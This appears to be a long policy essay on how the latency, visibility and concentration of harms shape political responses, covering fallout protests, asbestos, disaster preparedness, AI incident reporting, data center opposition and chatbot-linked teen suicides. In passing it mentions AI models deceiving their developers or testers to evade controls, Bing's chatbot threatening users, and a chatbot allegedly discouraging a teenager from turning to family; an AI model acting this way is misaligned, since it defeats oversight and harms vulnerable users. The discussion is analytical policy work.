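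Wittner, a historian sympathetic to the disarmament movement, considers public concern a key factor in the 1958 suspension, but he also gives the two leaders considerable credit and says the missile crisis gave the negotiations new impetus. Cousins was both a protest leader and a go-between, which makes it hard to separate the influence of public concern from that of the leaders. Higuchi's *Political Fallout* stresses that the treaty was also meant to curb radioactive contamination, an aim that histories of arms control tend to overlook.

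Protest probably explains why a test ban was a well-developed proposal by 1962, and the missile crisis better explains why the leaders agreed to one in 1963. In Kingdon's terms, the crisis opened a policy window for an existing solution. Protest had gone on since 1954 without producing a treaty, but if a test ban had not already been proposed, the two frightened governments could have made some other agreement, such as one on missiles.

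Observability also mattered to the governments, which could detect atmospheric explosions from far away but could not reliably identify underground tests without inspectors. The partial ban therefore covered the tests that most alarmed the public and left out the ones that were hardest to verify.

### After the tests moved underground

The arms race continued, and the United States carried out more than 600 further tests between 1964 and 1992, all of them underground and roughly twice as many as before the treaty. But protest against testing faded. Women Strike for Peace made the Vietnam War its main concern, and the St Louis committee renamed itself the Committee for Environmental Information and took up other kinds of pollution. A treaty banning all tests came only in 1996, and the US Senate rejected it three years later.

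The protests faded after testing moved underground, even though the new warheads were just as destructive. This is good evidence that fallout had brought in many people whom the danger of nuclear war had not. It is weaker evidence about observability, because the danger from fallout decreased along with the visible signs of it. Rosenthal found that strontium-90 in St Louis milk fell from about 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964 to about 9 by 1967, even though China and France went on testing in the atmosphere. The protests may also have faded because campaigners had won part of what they wanted, relations with the Soviet Union had improved, and American soldiers were dying in Vietnam.

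### Why 400 deaths can go unnoticed

Fallout could kill a large number of people without anyone being able to find the deaths in the statistics. Suppose that each of 1,000,000 people has a 20% chance of dying of cancer, independently of the others. On average 200,000 of them will die of it, but the actual number will differ somewhat by chance. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

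√(1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = √160,000 = 400

If fallout adds 400 deaths, the expected total rises to 200,400. Even without fallout, chance would produce a total that high about 16% of the time. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard deviations, or 800 deaths, before they take it as evidence of a real effect.

They would also need to know the underlying 20% rate very precisely. If heavier smoking had raised the rate to 20.1%, it would have caused 1,000 extra deaths, more than twice as many as the fallout. Studying more people doesn't solve this. Among 100 million people with the same added risk, fallout would kill 40,000, ten times the chance variation of 4,000, but the same rise from smoking would kill 100,000.

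Extra deaths are easier to notice when the disease is rare. If the same 400 deaths came from a cancer that normally kills 100 people in a million, the total would rise from 100 to 500, and doctors would notice. Similarly, strontium-90 in teeth was easy to detect because there was almost none before the tests.

Even severe fallout can be hard to detect in overall cancer figures. The US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout might account for as much as 1.6% of cancers among Marshall Islanders alive in the testing era, according to the National Security Archive. In a population of 10,000 where 20% die of cancer, 1.6% of the 2,000 cancer deaths would be 32, which is less than the standard deviation of 40 expected from chance.

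Estimates of the American death toll therefore rest on models of the dose people received, and they differ widely. Alvarez and Mangano cite a government estimate of 15,000 fatal cancers from worldwide fallout, and an economist's estimate of 395,000 to 695,000 excess deaths from the Nevada tests alone. Mangano's research group, which now owns about 100,000 of the baby teeth, compared individuals instead. Teeth from 20 male donors who had died of cancer by age 50 contained more than twice as much strontium-90 as 40 teeth from healthy donors. The sample is tiny, and nobody has replicated the result.

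### Near misses that insiders kept secret

A nuclear disaster that almost happened leaves no fallout to measure. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. Newspapers reported the crash, but the government did not disclose how close one of the bombs had come to exploding. A government engineer's 1969 review concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, but the review did not become public until 2013. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. The public learned of this only in the 1990s.

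The bomb at Goldsboro could have killed a great many people within hours, while the danger from strontium-90 was slow and uncertain. But the women who went on strike ten months later knew about strontium-90 and had no way of knowing about the switch.

Disclosure might have alarmed people less than one would expect. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to assess the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the failed one. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses took more risk than those who did not. They seemed to treat a lucky escape as evidence that the danger was under control.

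The way an event is described can reverse this. In later studies of hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious after hearing about a disaster that had almost happened, and less cautious after hearing about one that people had come through unharmed. Goldsboro can be described either way, as an accident in which only one switch held or as one in which the safety system worked.

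### Reporting rules for AI

Outsiders with instruments can sometimes overcome official secrecy, as Swedish monitors did when they detected fallout from Chernobyl in 1986. Worried citizens can't buy a comparable instrument for detecting harms from AI. Much of the evidence is in companies' records of conversations and internal tests. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) points out that without reporting laws, companies have little incentive to reveal problems that could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity.

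Lawmakers have begun to require companies to report AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act defines the "serious incidents" that companies must report, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines "critical safety incidents". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that these definitions will miss many incidents.

Most of the triggers apply only after harm has happened. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The company might know about the theft immediately but never learn what the thieves did with the model. SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers to get around controls is the only trigger in either law that clearly applies before any harm. By contrast, international health rules require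 governments to report even a single case of smallpox. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame, but as of April 2026 no binding AI rules required companies to report near misses in general.

Gomez and colleagues also criticise thresholds built around single incidents. SB 53's thresholds apply to "a single incident" that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the law has no provision for adding up smaller harms with a common cause. Yet OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation would reach the threshold. The harm also has no identifiable starting point, which a rule about incidents seems to need.

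To test the point, Gomez and colleagues designed a scheme for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied it to ten cases. Psychological harm from chatbots qualified only when they grouped many conversations together. The sample is small, and other assessors might have classified some cases differently, but the gap in the law exists regardless of the test's results.

They propose copying the way banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses exceed a set level. An AI company would similarly track how often its users show signs of serious distress, and report any unusual increase. Companies would have to agree on what to count, and start counting early enough to know what is usual. The difficulty with cancer deaths also applies here, because some of those 500,000 people would have been ill without ever using a chatbot, and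 OpenAI's figure does not show how many.

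## Timing: harms that come late or slowly

Nobody can measure a harm that has not appeared yet, even with perfect instruments. Asbestos can kill people 40 years after they breathe in the dust, and by then the factory may have closed and the minister who allowed it may be dead.

Latency, gradual accumulation and irreversibility are easy to confuse. A harm with a long latency can sometimes be prevented. Tuberculosis, for example, can lie dormant for years, and a doctor who finds it in time can treat it. With gradual accumulation, each addition is too small to attract attention. If pollution grows by 2% a year, it rises by about 8% in a four-year term of office but doubles in 35 years, so no single government presides over much of the increase. Irreversibility means that past a certain point nobody can undo the harm or stop it from coming. A fish stock that has shrunk for decades can still recover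 if fishing stops, unless so few fish remain that it collapses.

A delay between exposure and harm does the most damage when the harm is irreversible. A hypothetical building material kills 100 people for every year of use, each of them 40 years after exposure. If the government bans it on the day of the first death, 4,000 people are already going to die of it. The deaths will continue at the same rate for another 40 years, and the ban will seem to have achieved nothing throughout that time.

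### Asbestos, 1898 to 1998

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. The British government did not decide to ban all forms of asbestos until 1998. Gee and Greenberg trace the hundred years in between in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

A year after Deane's report, a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that the disease was now less likely because factories took more trouble over dust. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. By 1918 insurers in the United States and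 Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

The first health study of asbestos workers, published in 1930, examined 363 people. It found asbestosis in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more, and in none of those with less than four years' exposure. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations the following year, but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

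Murray's reassurance illustrates what Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Lung cancer from asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to appear, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes about 40. Today's patients are therefore ill because of dust levels decades ago. A company can always reply that its factories are cleaner now, and it takes another 20 to 40 years to find out whether those cleaner factories are safe, by which time they may be cleaner still. Workers also drew comfort from the healthy pensioners at the company's annual party, but did not see the ones who had died.

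The long latency of asbestos disease delayed victims' complaints as well as the scientific evidence. One surgeon, as a student and trainee in London between 1966 and 1973, walked through hospital tunnels with damaged asbestos insulation. He had no symptoms to complain about at the time. He died of mesothelioma at 47, and his family won £1.15 million in 2000.

Latency explains only part of the delay. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, after the company's directors had tried to suppress the finding. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Yet imports into EU countries did not peak until the mid-1970s, and OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, dates the peak in North America and Australia to the same decade. The EU did not adopt a ban until 1999.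 Substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, but industry cartels had held them back, and asbestos stayed cheap because its makers did not pay for most of the illness. Money therefore explains the delay after 1964 better than ignorance does, though ignorance is a reasonable explanation for much of the delay before then.

In 1982 British television showed a documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman who had developed mesothelioma after working at an asbestos plant for a few months. Doll thought the programme emotional and unscientific. In response to the documentary, the government carried out the recommendations of an inquiry that had reported three years earlier, and then tightened the dust limits further. In Kingdon's terms, the solution was already available and the film opened the policy window.

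Around 2000, researchers expected asbestos to kill between 250,000 and 400,000 people in the EU over the following 35 years. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands.

### What elections reward

Economists usually give a future harm less weight than a present one, because money set aside today can earn a return in the meantime. At 5% a year, a harm worth 1,000 in 30 years counts today as

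1,000 / 1.05^30 ≈ 231

It is therefore worth spending up to 231 now to prevent the harm, or up to 552 at a discount rate of 2%. A politician who looks only as far as the next election counts it as zero at either rate. One who hopes for a long career still gives it little weight. If a politician has a 60% chance of winning each of the next seven elections and cares about the harm only if still in office, the 231 falls to about 6.

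Real politicians may care about more than re-election, and voters might reward foresight. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters do. They compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties with federal spending there over the three years before each election. They separated disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote by following each county over time and controlling for national swings and disaster damage.

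Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

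Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. An extra 1% of preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, and damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so each extra dollar saved

(0.00105 × $47 billion) / (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

Including later savings, the total is about $15, if future benefits are discounted at 4% a year and flood walls and similar projects lose 6% of their value each year. This estimate is imprecise, because the margin of error on the 0.105% figure implies first-cycle savings from under $2 to about $13. It is also an average for past projects, and the next project would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

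The paper found that relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over the full three years, so its results do not suggest simple short-sightedness, despite its title. Voters responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, not to collective relief such as clearing debris. They may have cared more about whether they could see the money in their own bank accounts than about when it arrived.

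Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters care little about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election. Raising spending on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as raising spending on relief, even though the survey mentioned higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Voters had also approved 9 of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness, although some of these took place shortly after a disaster.

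The two sets of findings are compatible. Survey respondents learn what a governor has spent on prevention, but most voters never hear about it, and Gilens and colleagues suggest that this is why voters don't reward such spending. Many people may also support prevention without treating it as a priority. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees and other flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called flood protection their top concern. Naming a single top concern is a stricter test than naming two priorities, but the drop is still large.

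### Collingridge's dilemma

A government that cares about distant harms still has to know what to change. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that a technology can be controlled early on, but too little is known then about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". People have built factories, taken jobs and formed habits around the technology, and its owners have money to defend it. Profits at Turner Brothers, the asbestos company whose workers Doll had studied, peaked in 1965, a year after most experts had accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma.

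Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open so that a society never depends on just one. He also favoured many small production units over a few huge ones, because small mistakes are easier to correct.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with forty years of experience and finds it less severe than it sounds. New technologies can do harm in familiar ways. A new engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand, so regulators don't have to wait decades to learn what it will do. Rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up, and the controls more or less caught up. But the article counts catching up as success only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

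According to the same article, risks have proved harder to manage when they work through a mechanism nobody had identified before, depend heavily on how people react to the technology, or come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. AI seems to fit at least the last two descriptions. Its effects depend on what users do with it, and the same model can write a poem or find a weakness in a hospital's software.

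### The argument for waiting

One response to early uncertainty is to hold off. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect several examples from American debates. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The venture capitalist Martin Casado wanted no new kinds of regulation until researchers understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. In its simplest form, the argument runs:

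1. Nobody knows whether the most serious harms from AI will ever happen.
2. Restrictions have costs now, in lost benefits and lost freedom.
3. If serious harm does begin, there will be time to notice it and respond.
4. Governments should therefore wait for demonstrated harm before imposing restrictions.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend versions of the first three claims but do not recommend simply waiting. They call the risk of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. With AI there are no similar past events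 to count and no precise models, and forecasters' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude.

Even if all this is true, it may not support delay, because a risk can exist even when its probability is unknown. Astronomers studied the asteroid without waiting for an impact. If research can determine how dangerous AI is, governments have a reason to pay for that research soon, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want.

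The claim about costs in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) has good historical support. The paper describes how the US government, worried about criminals, restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, most people would never have known what they were missing. Criminals do use encryption, though, so society accepted this harm more than it avoided it. The restrictions were also a mistake the government could reverse, unlike exposure to asbestos, whose fibres nobody can remove from the lungs.

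Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends most on people having time to respond. They expect organisations to try an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone had told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, they expect it would soon be taken out of service. They acknowledge that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

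Trial and error works well for failures that show up early and on a small scale. Asbestos would have passed a four-year trial, since the 1930 study found no asbestosis in anyone with less than four years' exposure. An AI system that deceived its testers would also pass its trials, so relying on trial and error requires developers to be good at detecting deception before they hand over anything important to AI.

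The argument also fits gradual harms poorly, because there may never be a first clear case. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry more about slow damage, such as rising inequality and a declining free press, than about a sudden catastrophe. Waiting for evidence also doesn't justify ignoring harms for which evidence already exists. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that the argument does not extend to laws on present problems such as deepfakes.

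### The argument for acting earlier

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Some harms become irreversible before anyone can demonstrate them.
2. Good evidence will not appear by itself, because companies hold much of it and have reasons not to collect or publish it.
3. Some early measures are cheap, and governments can withdraw them if the danger turns out to be small.

From these it follows that governments should take at least the cheap measures before anyone has demonstrated serious harm.

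A simple calculation shows how much depends on irreversibility. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of acting now and L the damage if nobody acts. Let s be the share of that damage that can no longer be prevented once the first clear harm has appeared. Acting early wastes C if the danger was not real, and waiting loses s × L if it was. If early action would work completely, and later action would cost the same, acting early is better when

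p × s × L > (1 − p) × C

If p = 5%, C = 10 and L = 1,000, the right-hand side is 9.5. If a tenth of the damage is unavoidable after the first clear harm, the left-hand side is 5 and waiting is better. If nine-tenths is unavoidable, the left-hand side is 45 and acting is better. Two people can therefore agree on how likely a disaster is but disagree about policy, because only one of them expects a warning in time to prevent most of the damage.

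Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI because nobody has a sound basis for choosing p. If p is 0.1% instead of 5%, waiting is better even if nine-tenths of the damage is unavoidable. This is a serious objection to expensive restrictions but a weaker one to cheap measures, because even a small p may justify acting when C is close to zero.

Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers warn companies against writing about dangers because the documents may be used in court.

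Casper and colleagues also draw a parallel with tobacco. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", print this beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking but proves little, because people facing a false alarm would also ask for evidence. The evidence was also stronger for tobacco, since Doll and others had published strong data linking smoking to lung cancer by 1965, whereas campaigners had no comparable data on catastrophic AI risk in 2024.

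The premise about cheap measures rests on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Companies may fear that such rules will lead to stricter ones, but Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers that stricter rules were necessary.

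Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so the two sides agree more than the titles of their work suggest. They still disagree about substantive restrictions, such as requiring a licence to release a powerful model. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such restrictions would gain a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm, for example by strengthening hospitals' computer security and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

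However, resilience is a form of preparedness, and Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward preparedness. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, and they mainly blame the slow and divided American system of government. The lack of electoral reward is another likely reason, and it would remain even if Congress worked smoothly.

### When prevention works

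Successful prevention leaves little to see. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so in 2000 they might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. Governments and companies worldwide spent years and, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars repairing this fault, known as the Y2K bug. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated.

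The New Year would have been quiet if the repairs had worked, but also if there had been little to repair. Comparisons between countries are more informative. Sceptics point out that Italy and South Korea did much less to prepare and had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied less on old programs and benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. Some unrepaired faults did cause harm. In Sheffield, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Still, some of the money probably went on systems that would have been cheaper to repair after they failed.

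Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may overlook preparedness because they cannot see how bad a flood would have been without the flood wall. They contrast this with airport security, which was highly visible to travellers after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and received large investments.

Governments can sometimes make less obvious prevention visible. In the late 1990s the US disaster agency's Project Impact gave grants to 57 communities and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in vote share for the president's party was about 1.9 percentage points more favourable in counties with these communities than in other counties, though Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes. In February 2001 an earthquake struck the Seattle area on the same day that the new administration cancelled the programme. People later credited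 Project Impact with limiting the damage.

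## Attribution and concentration: AI harms that people protest against

A harm can appear early and be easy to see, yet provoke little political response, because each victim may lose too little to take political action or may not know whom to blame.

Suppose a new facility costs other people $1 million. If 1,000 residents share the loss equally, each loses $1,000, which is enough to justify going to a meeting. If 100 million people share it, each loses one cent, which is too little to give up an evening for. Even the residents have some reason to stay at home, since the others might win without them. If one more person at the meeting raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, going is worth only $10 to that person. But one person is more likely to affect the outcome in a small town than in a group of millions, and neighbours notice who didn't come.

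In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether people perceive the costs and benefits as falling on a few or on many, and argued that each combination leads to a different kind of politics.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits go to a few | Interest-group politics: both sides organise, as when neighbours fight a developer | Client politics: the winners lobby quietly and the losers hardly notice, as with a tax break for one industry |
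| Benefits go to many | Entrepreneurial politics: the losers fight hard and the winners barely pay attention, so the policy needs a champion, as car safety had in Ralph Nader | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise, and broad public opinion matters more, as with old-age pensions |

Wilson's grid classifies policies, so we apply it to a harm by considering a law against the technology that causes it. The people the technology hurts would benefit from the law, and the companies that sell or use it would usually bear the cost. Most restrictions on AI therefore belong in the column where costs fall on a few. Whether they lead to a contest between evenly matched sides or need a champion to push them through depends on how concentrated the harm is and whether the victims blame AI for it.

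### Data centers

For years data centers were closer to client politics. States offered them tax breaks, and the *Data Center Opinion Project* (University of Virginia, 2026) describes what public opinion there was as mostly favourable. The AI boom then brought very large facilities to many more places. In the university's June 2026 survey of more than 3,200 American adults, 65% opposed a data center in their area and fewer than one in five supported one.

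Noise and competition for water mostly affect the neighbours. Higher electricity bills would be a more diffuse harm, since they would affect everyone the utility serves, but not necessarily a tiny one. Shivaram (2026) cites a 2024 study for Virginia's government, which found that residents could be paying up to $37 more a month for energy by 2040, or up to $444 more a year.

Many people already blame data centers for higher energy bills. According to *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a Pew survey found that 38% of Americans thought data centers made home energy costs worse, while 6% thought they helped. The larger group may be wrong about the effect so far. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026) estimates that a 10% increase in data center capacity lowered average household electricity prices by about 0.4%. This could be because much of the cost of a power grid is fixed, and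 a large new customer helps pay for it.

Developers might have chosen states where they expected cheap power, so the study used differences in capacity predicted from the length of each state's roads in the 1947 interstate highway plan. This method fails if highways affected electricity prices in some other way, and an average can hide a steep rise in one town. But if the estimate is roughly right, one of the most common complaints about data centers was politically powerful even though it was false for the average household.

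Residents did much of the early organising. In Hanover County, Virginia, hundreds of residents from both parties turned up to protest. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) quotes a campaigner who thought the speed of the boom had caught established groups off guard and forced communities to start the work themselves. Established groups soon joined in. The environmental group Food & Water Watch supported a moratorium bill in New York, and climate activists and democratic socialists in Seattle held public discussions months before anyone announced a large project there. Mahoney reports that more than half of the November 2026 ballot measures began with citizens rather than elected officials.

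CNBC counted 41 of these local measures across 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 of them (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centers.

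A separate count in *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) includes only ballot questions specifically about data centers. The industry lost all 42, with 60% to 88% of voters taking the restrictive side. About three-quarters of the places had voted Republican in the 2024 presidential election. The margins probably overstate opposition in the country as a whole, because these were places where somebody had cared enough to get the question on the ballot.

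Statewide action has been harder to achieve. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for large data centers on 4 June 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Instead of signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on 14 July that paused state environmental permits for up to a year for new facilities that could use 50 megawatts or more. Facilities Dive describes the order as narrower than the bill, which also sets requirements for existing data centers.

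Hochul had until the end of the year to sign the bill, veto it or ask for changes (King, 2026). On 2 December it was still on its way to her desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). New York had a moratorium by then, but the bill had not become law.

Data centers also have concentrated benefits, which can defeat a restriction. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that Maine's governor vetoed a similar moratorium because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas promoted his state as a centre for AI in 2025, but a year later he made it the second state to pause construction, according to PBS. New Jersey instead passed three laws to protect electricity customers, one of which sets up a separate process for deciding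 what data centers pay, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026).

### Restrictions in places without a project

Miklian counted 603 local restrictions in 445 counties between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. Local governments were most likely to act soon after a company announced a project. In the month of the announcement and the next five months, a county's monthly chance of getting its first restriction was about 1.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The usual rate was about 0.1%. The difference later shrank to less than half a point.

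Yet 256 of the 445 counties had no recorded project when they adopted their first restriction. Counties with a project were more likely to adopt a restriction (27%, compared with 10% of those without). But if only injured people mobilised, we would not expect so many restrictions in counties without a project. Residents there had presumably heard about data centers elsewhere and could picture one in their own town.

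News coverage may help people identify a target. Miklian found local reporting on the project in 95 counties, and in 22 of these, citizens had already taken some action by the month of the announcement. The same was true in only 9 of the 96 counties where he found no local reporting. But counties with more reporters may also have more activists, and both groups of counties later adopted restrictions at about the same rate.

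The restrictions may have stopped fewer projects than the vote totals suggest. Miklian looked at 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement. By October 2026, 16% of them had started construction, compared with 47% of other projects. But developers had announced most of the 110 only that year, which left less time to start building. After allowing for this and for project size, the gap was about 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

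One likely reason is that a pause often covers only new applications. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large data centers in March 2026 but let two projects already in the permit process continue. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to organise against, but by then a pause on new applications is too late to stop that project.

### A building or AI?

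Many voters apparently opposed data centers simply because they disliked a big, noisy building, and votes cast for that reason are weak evidence of attitudes to AI. An activist told Fortune (2025) that the conflict was between residents and "people who want to industrialize where we live". Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself.

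In the University of Virginia's survey, the most common words in opponents' own explanations were "water", "resources" and "environment". But respondents also rated how much each of five listed factors, including AI development, had influenced their view, and close to 80% of opponents said that all five had. Selecting a factor from a list is much easier than thinking of it unprompted, which is the same difference as the one between concern and salience. This suggests that many opponents have some objection to AI but think of water first.

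Gallup also found that 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data center in March 2026, while 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. An ordinary building would be unlikely to draw more opposition than a reactor, so AI's reputation may be adding to the opposition. However, both surveys mentioned AI in the question, so they can't separate opposition to AI from opposition to data centers in general. A better test would ask half of the respondents about a data center for AI and the other half about an identical one for storing photographs and films.

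The university also asked people who did not support a data center what one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which suggests that many people object to costs that a company could compensate them for. But 22% said they would need more than $1 million. Some of them may object on principle, although people can also name any price when the question is hypothetical.

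Some political leaders do connect data centers with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders published a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) recounts that a few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new data centers nationwide. Unlike a local ban, which mainly moves a data center elsewhere, a national pause would slow the industry.

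The objection is largely right about motives, so the votes are poor evidence of public demand for AI safety. A developer that supplied its own power and used little water might win over many opponents. But the votes are still good evidence about attribution and concentration, because the industry met its most successful resistance over harms that residents could connect to a particular site.

### Chatbots and young people

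Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him at length and discouraged him from turning to his family.

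These harms are highly concentrated, and the conversations left a written record that the parents could read. OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 users a week show possible signs of serious distress covers far more people but doesn't identify any of them. The cause of the two deaths is still open to dispute. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's lawsuit over Setzer's death, so no jury ruled on whether the chatbot was to blame.

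Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several prominent warnings about human extinction, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. They argue that any parent can imagine losing a child, and that a vivid case makes such deaths seem more common than they may be. Searches reflect curiosity rather than support for a law, but the timing of the rise is hard to explain without the news coverage.

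California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, regulates "companion" chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. They must also take steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

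State Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January, before Adam Raine died, so the Raines' lawsuit cannot explain why it existed, even though Newsom signed it less than seven weeks after they sued. Garcia's campaign for the bill fits Wilson's entrepreneurial politics well. Parents in general stood to benefit but had not organised, a few companies would bear the costs, and Garcia, a bereaved mother with a senator's support, drew attention to the problem.

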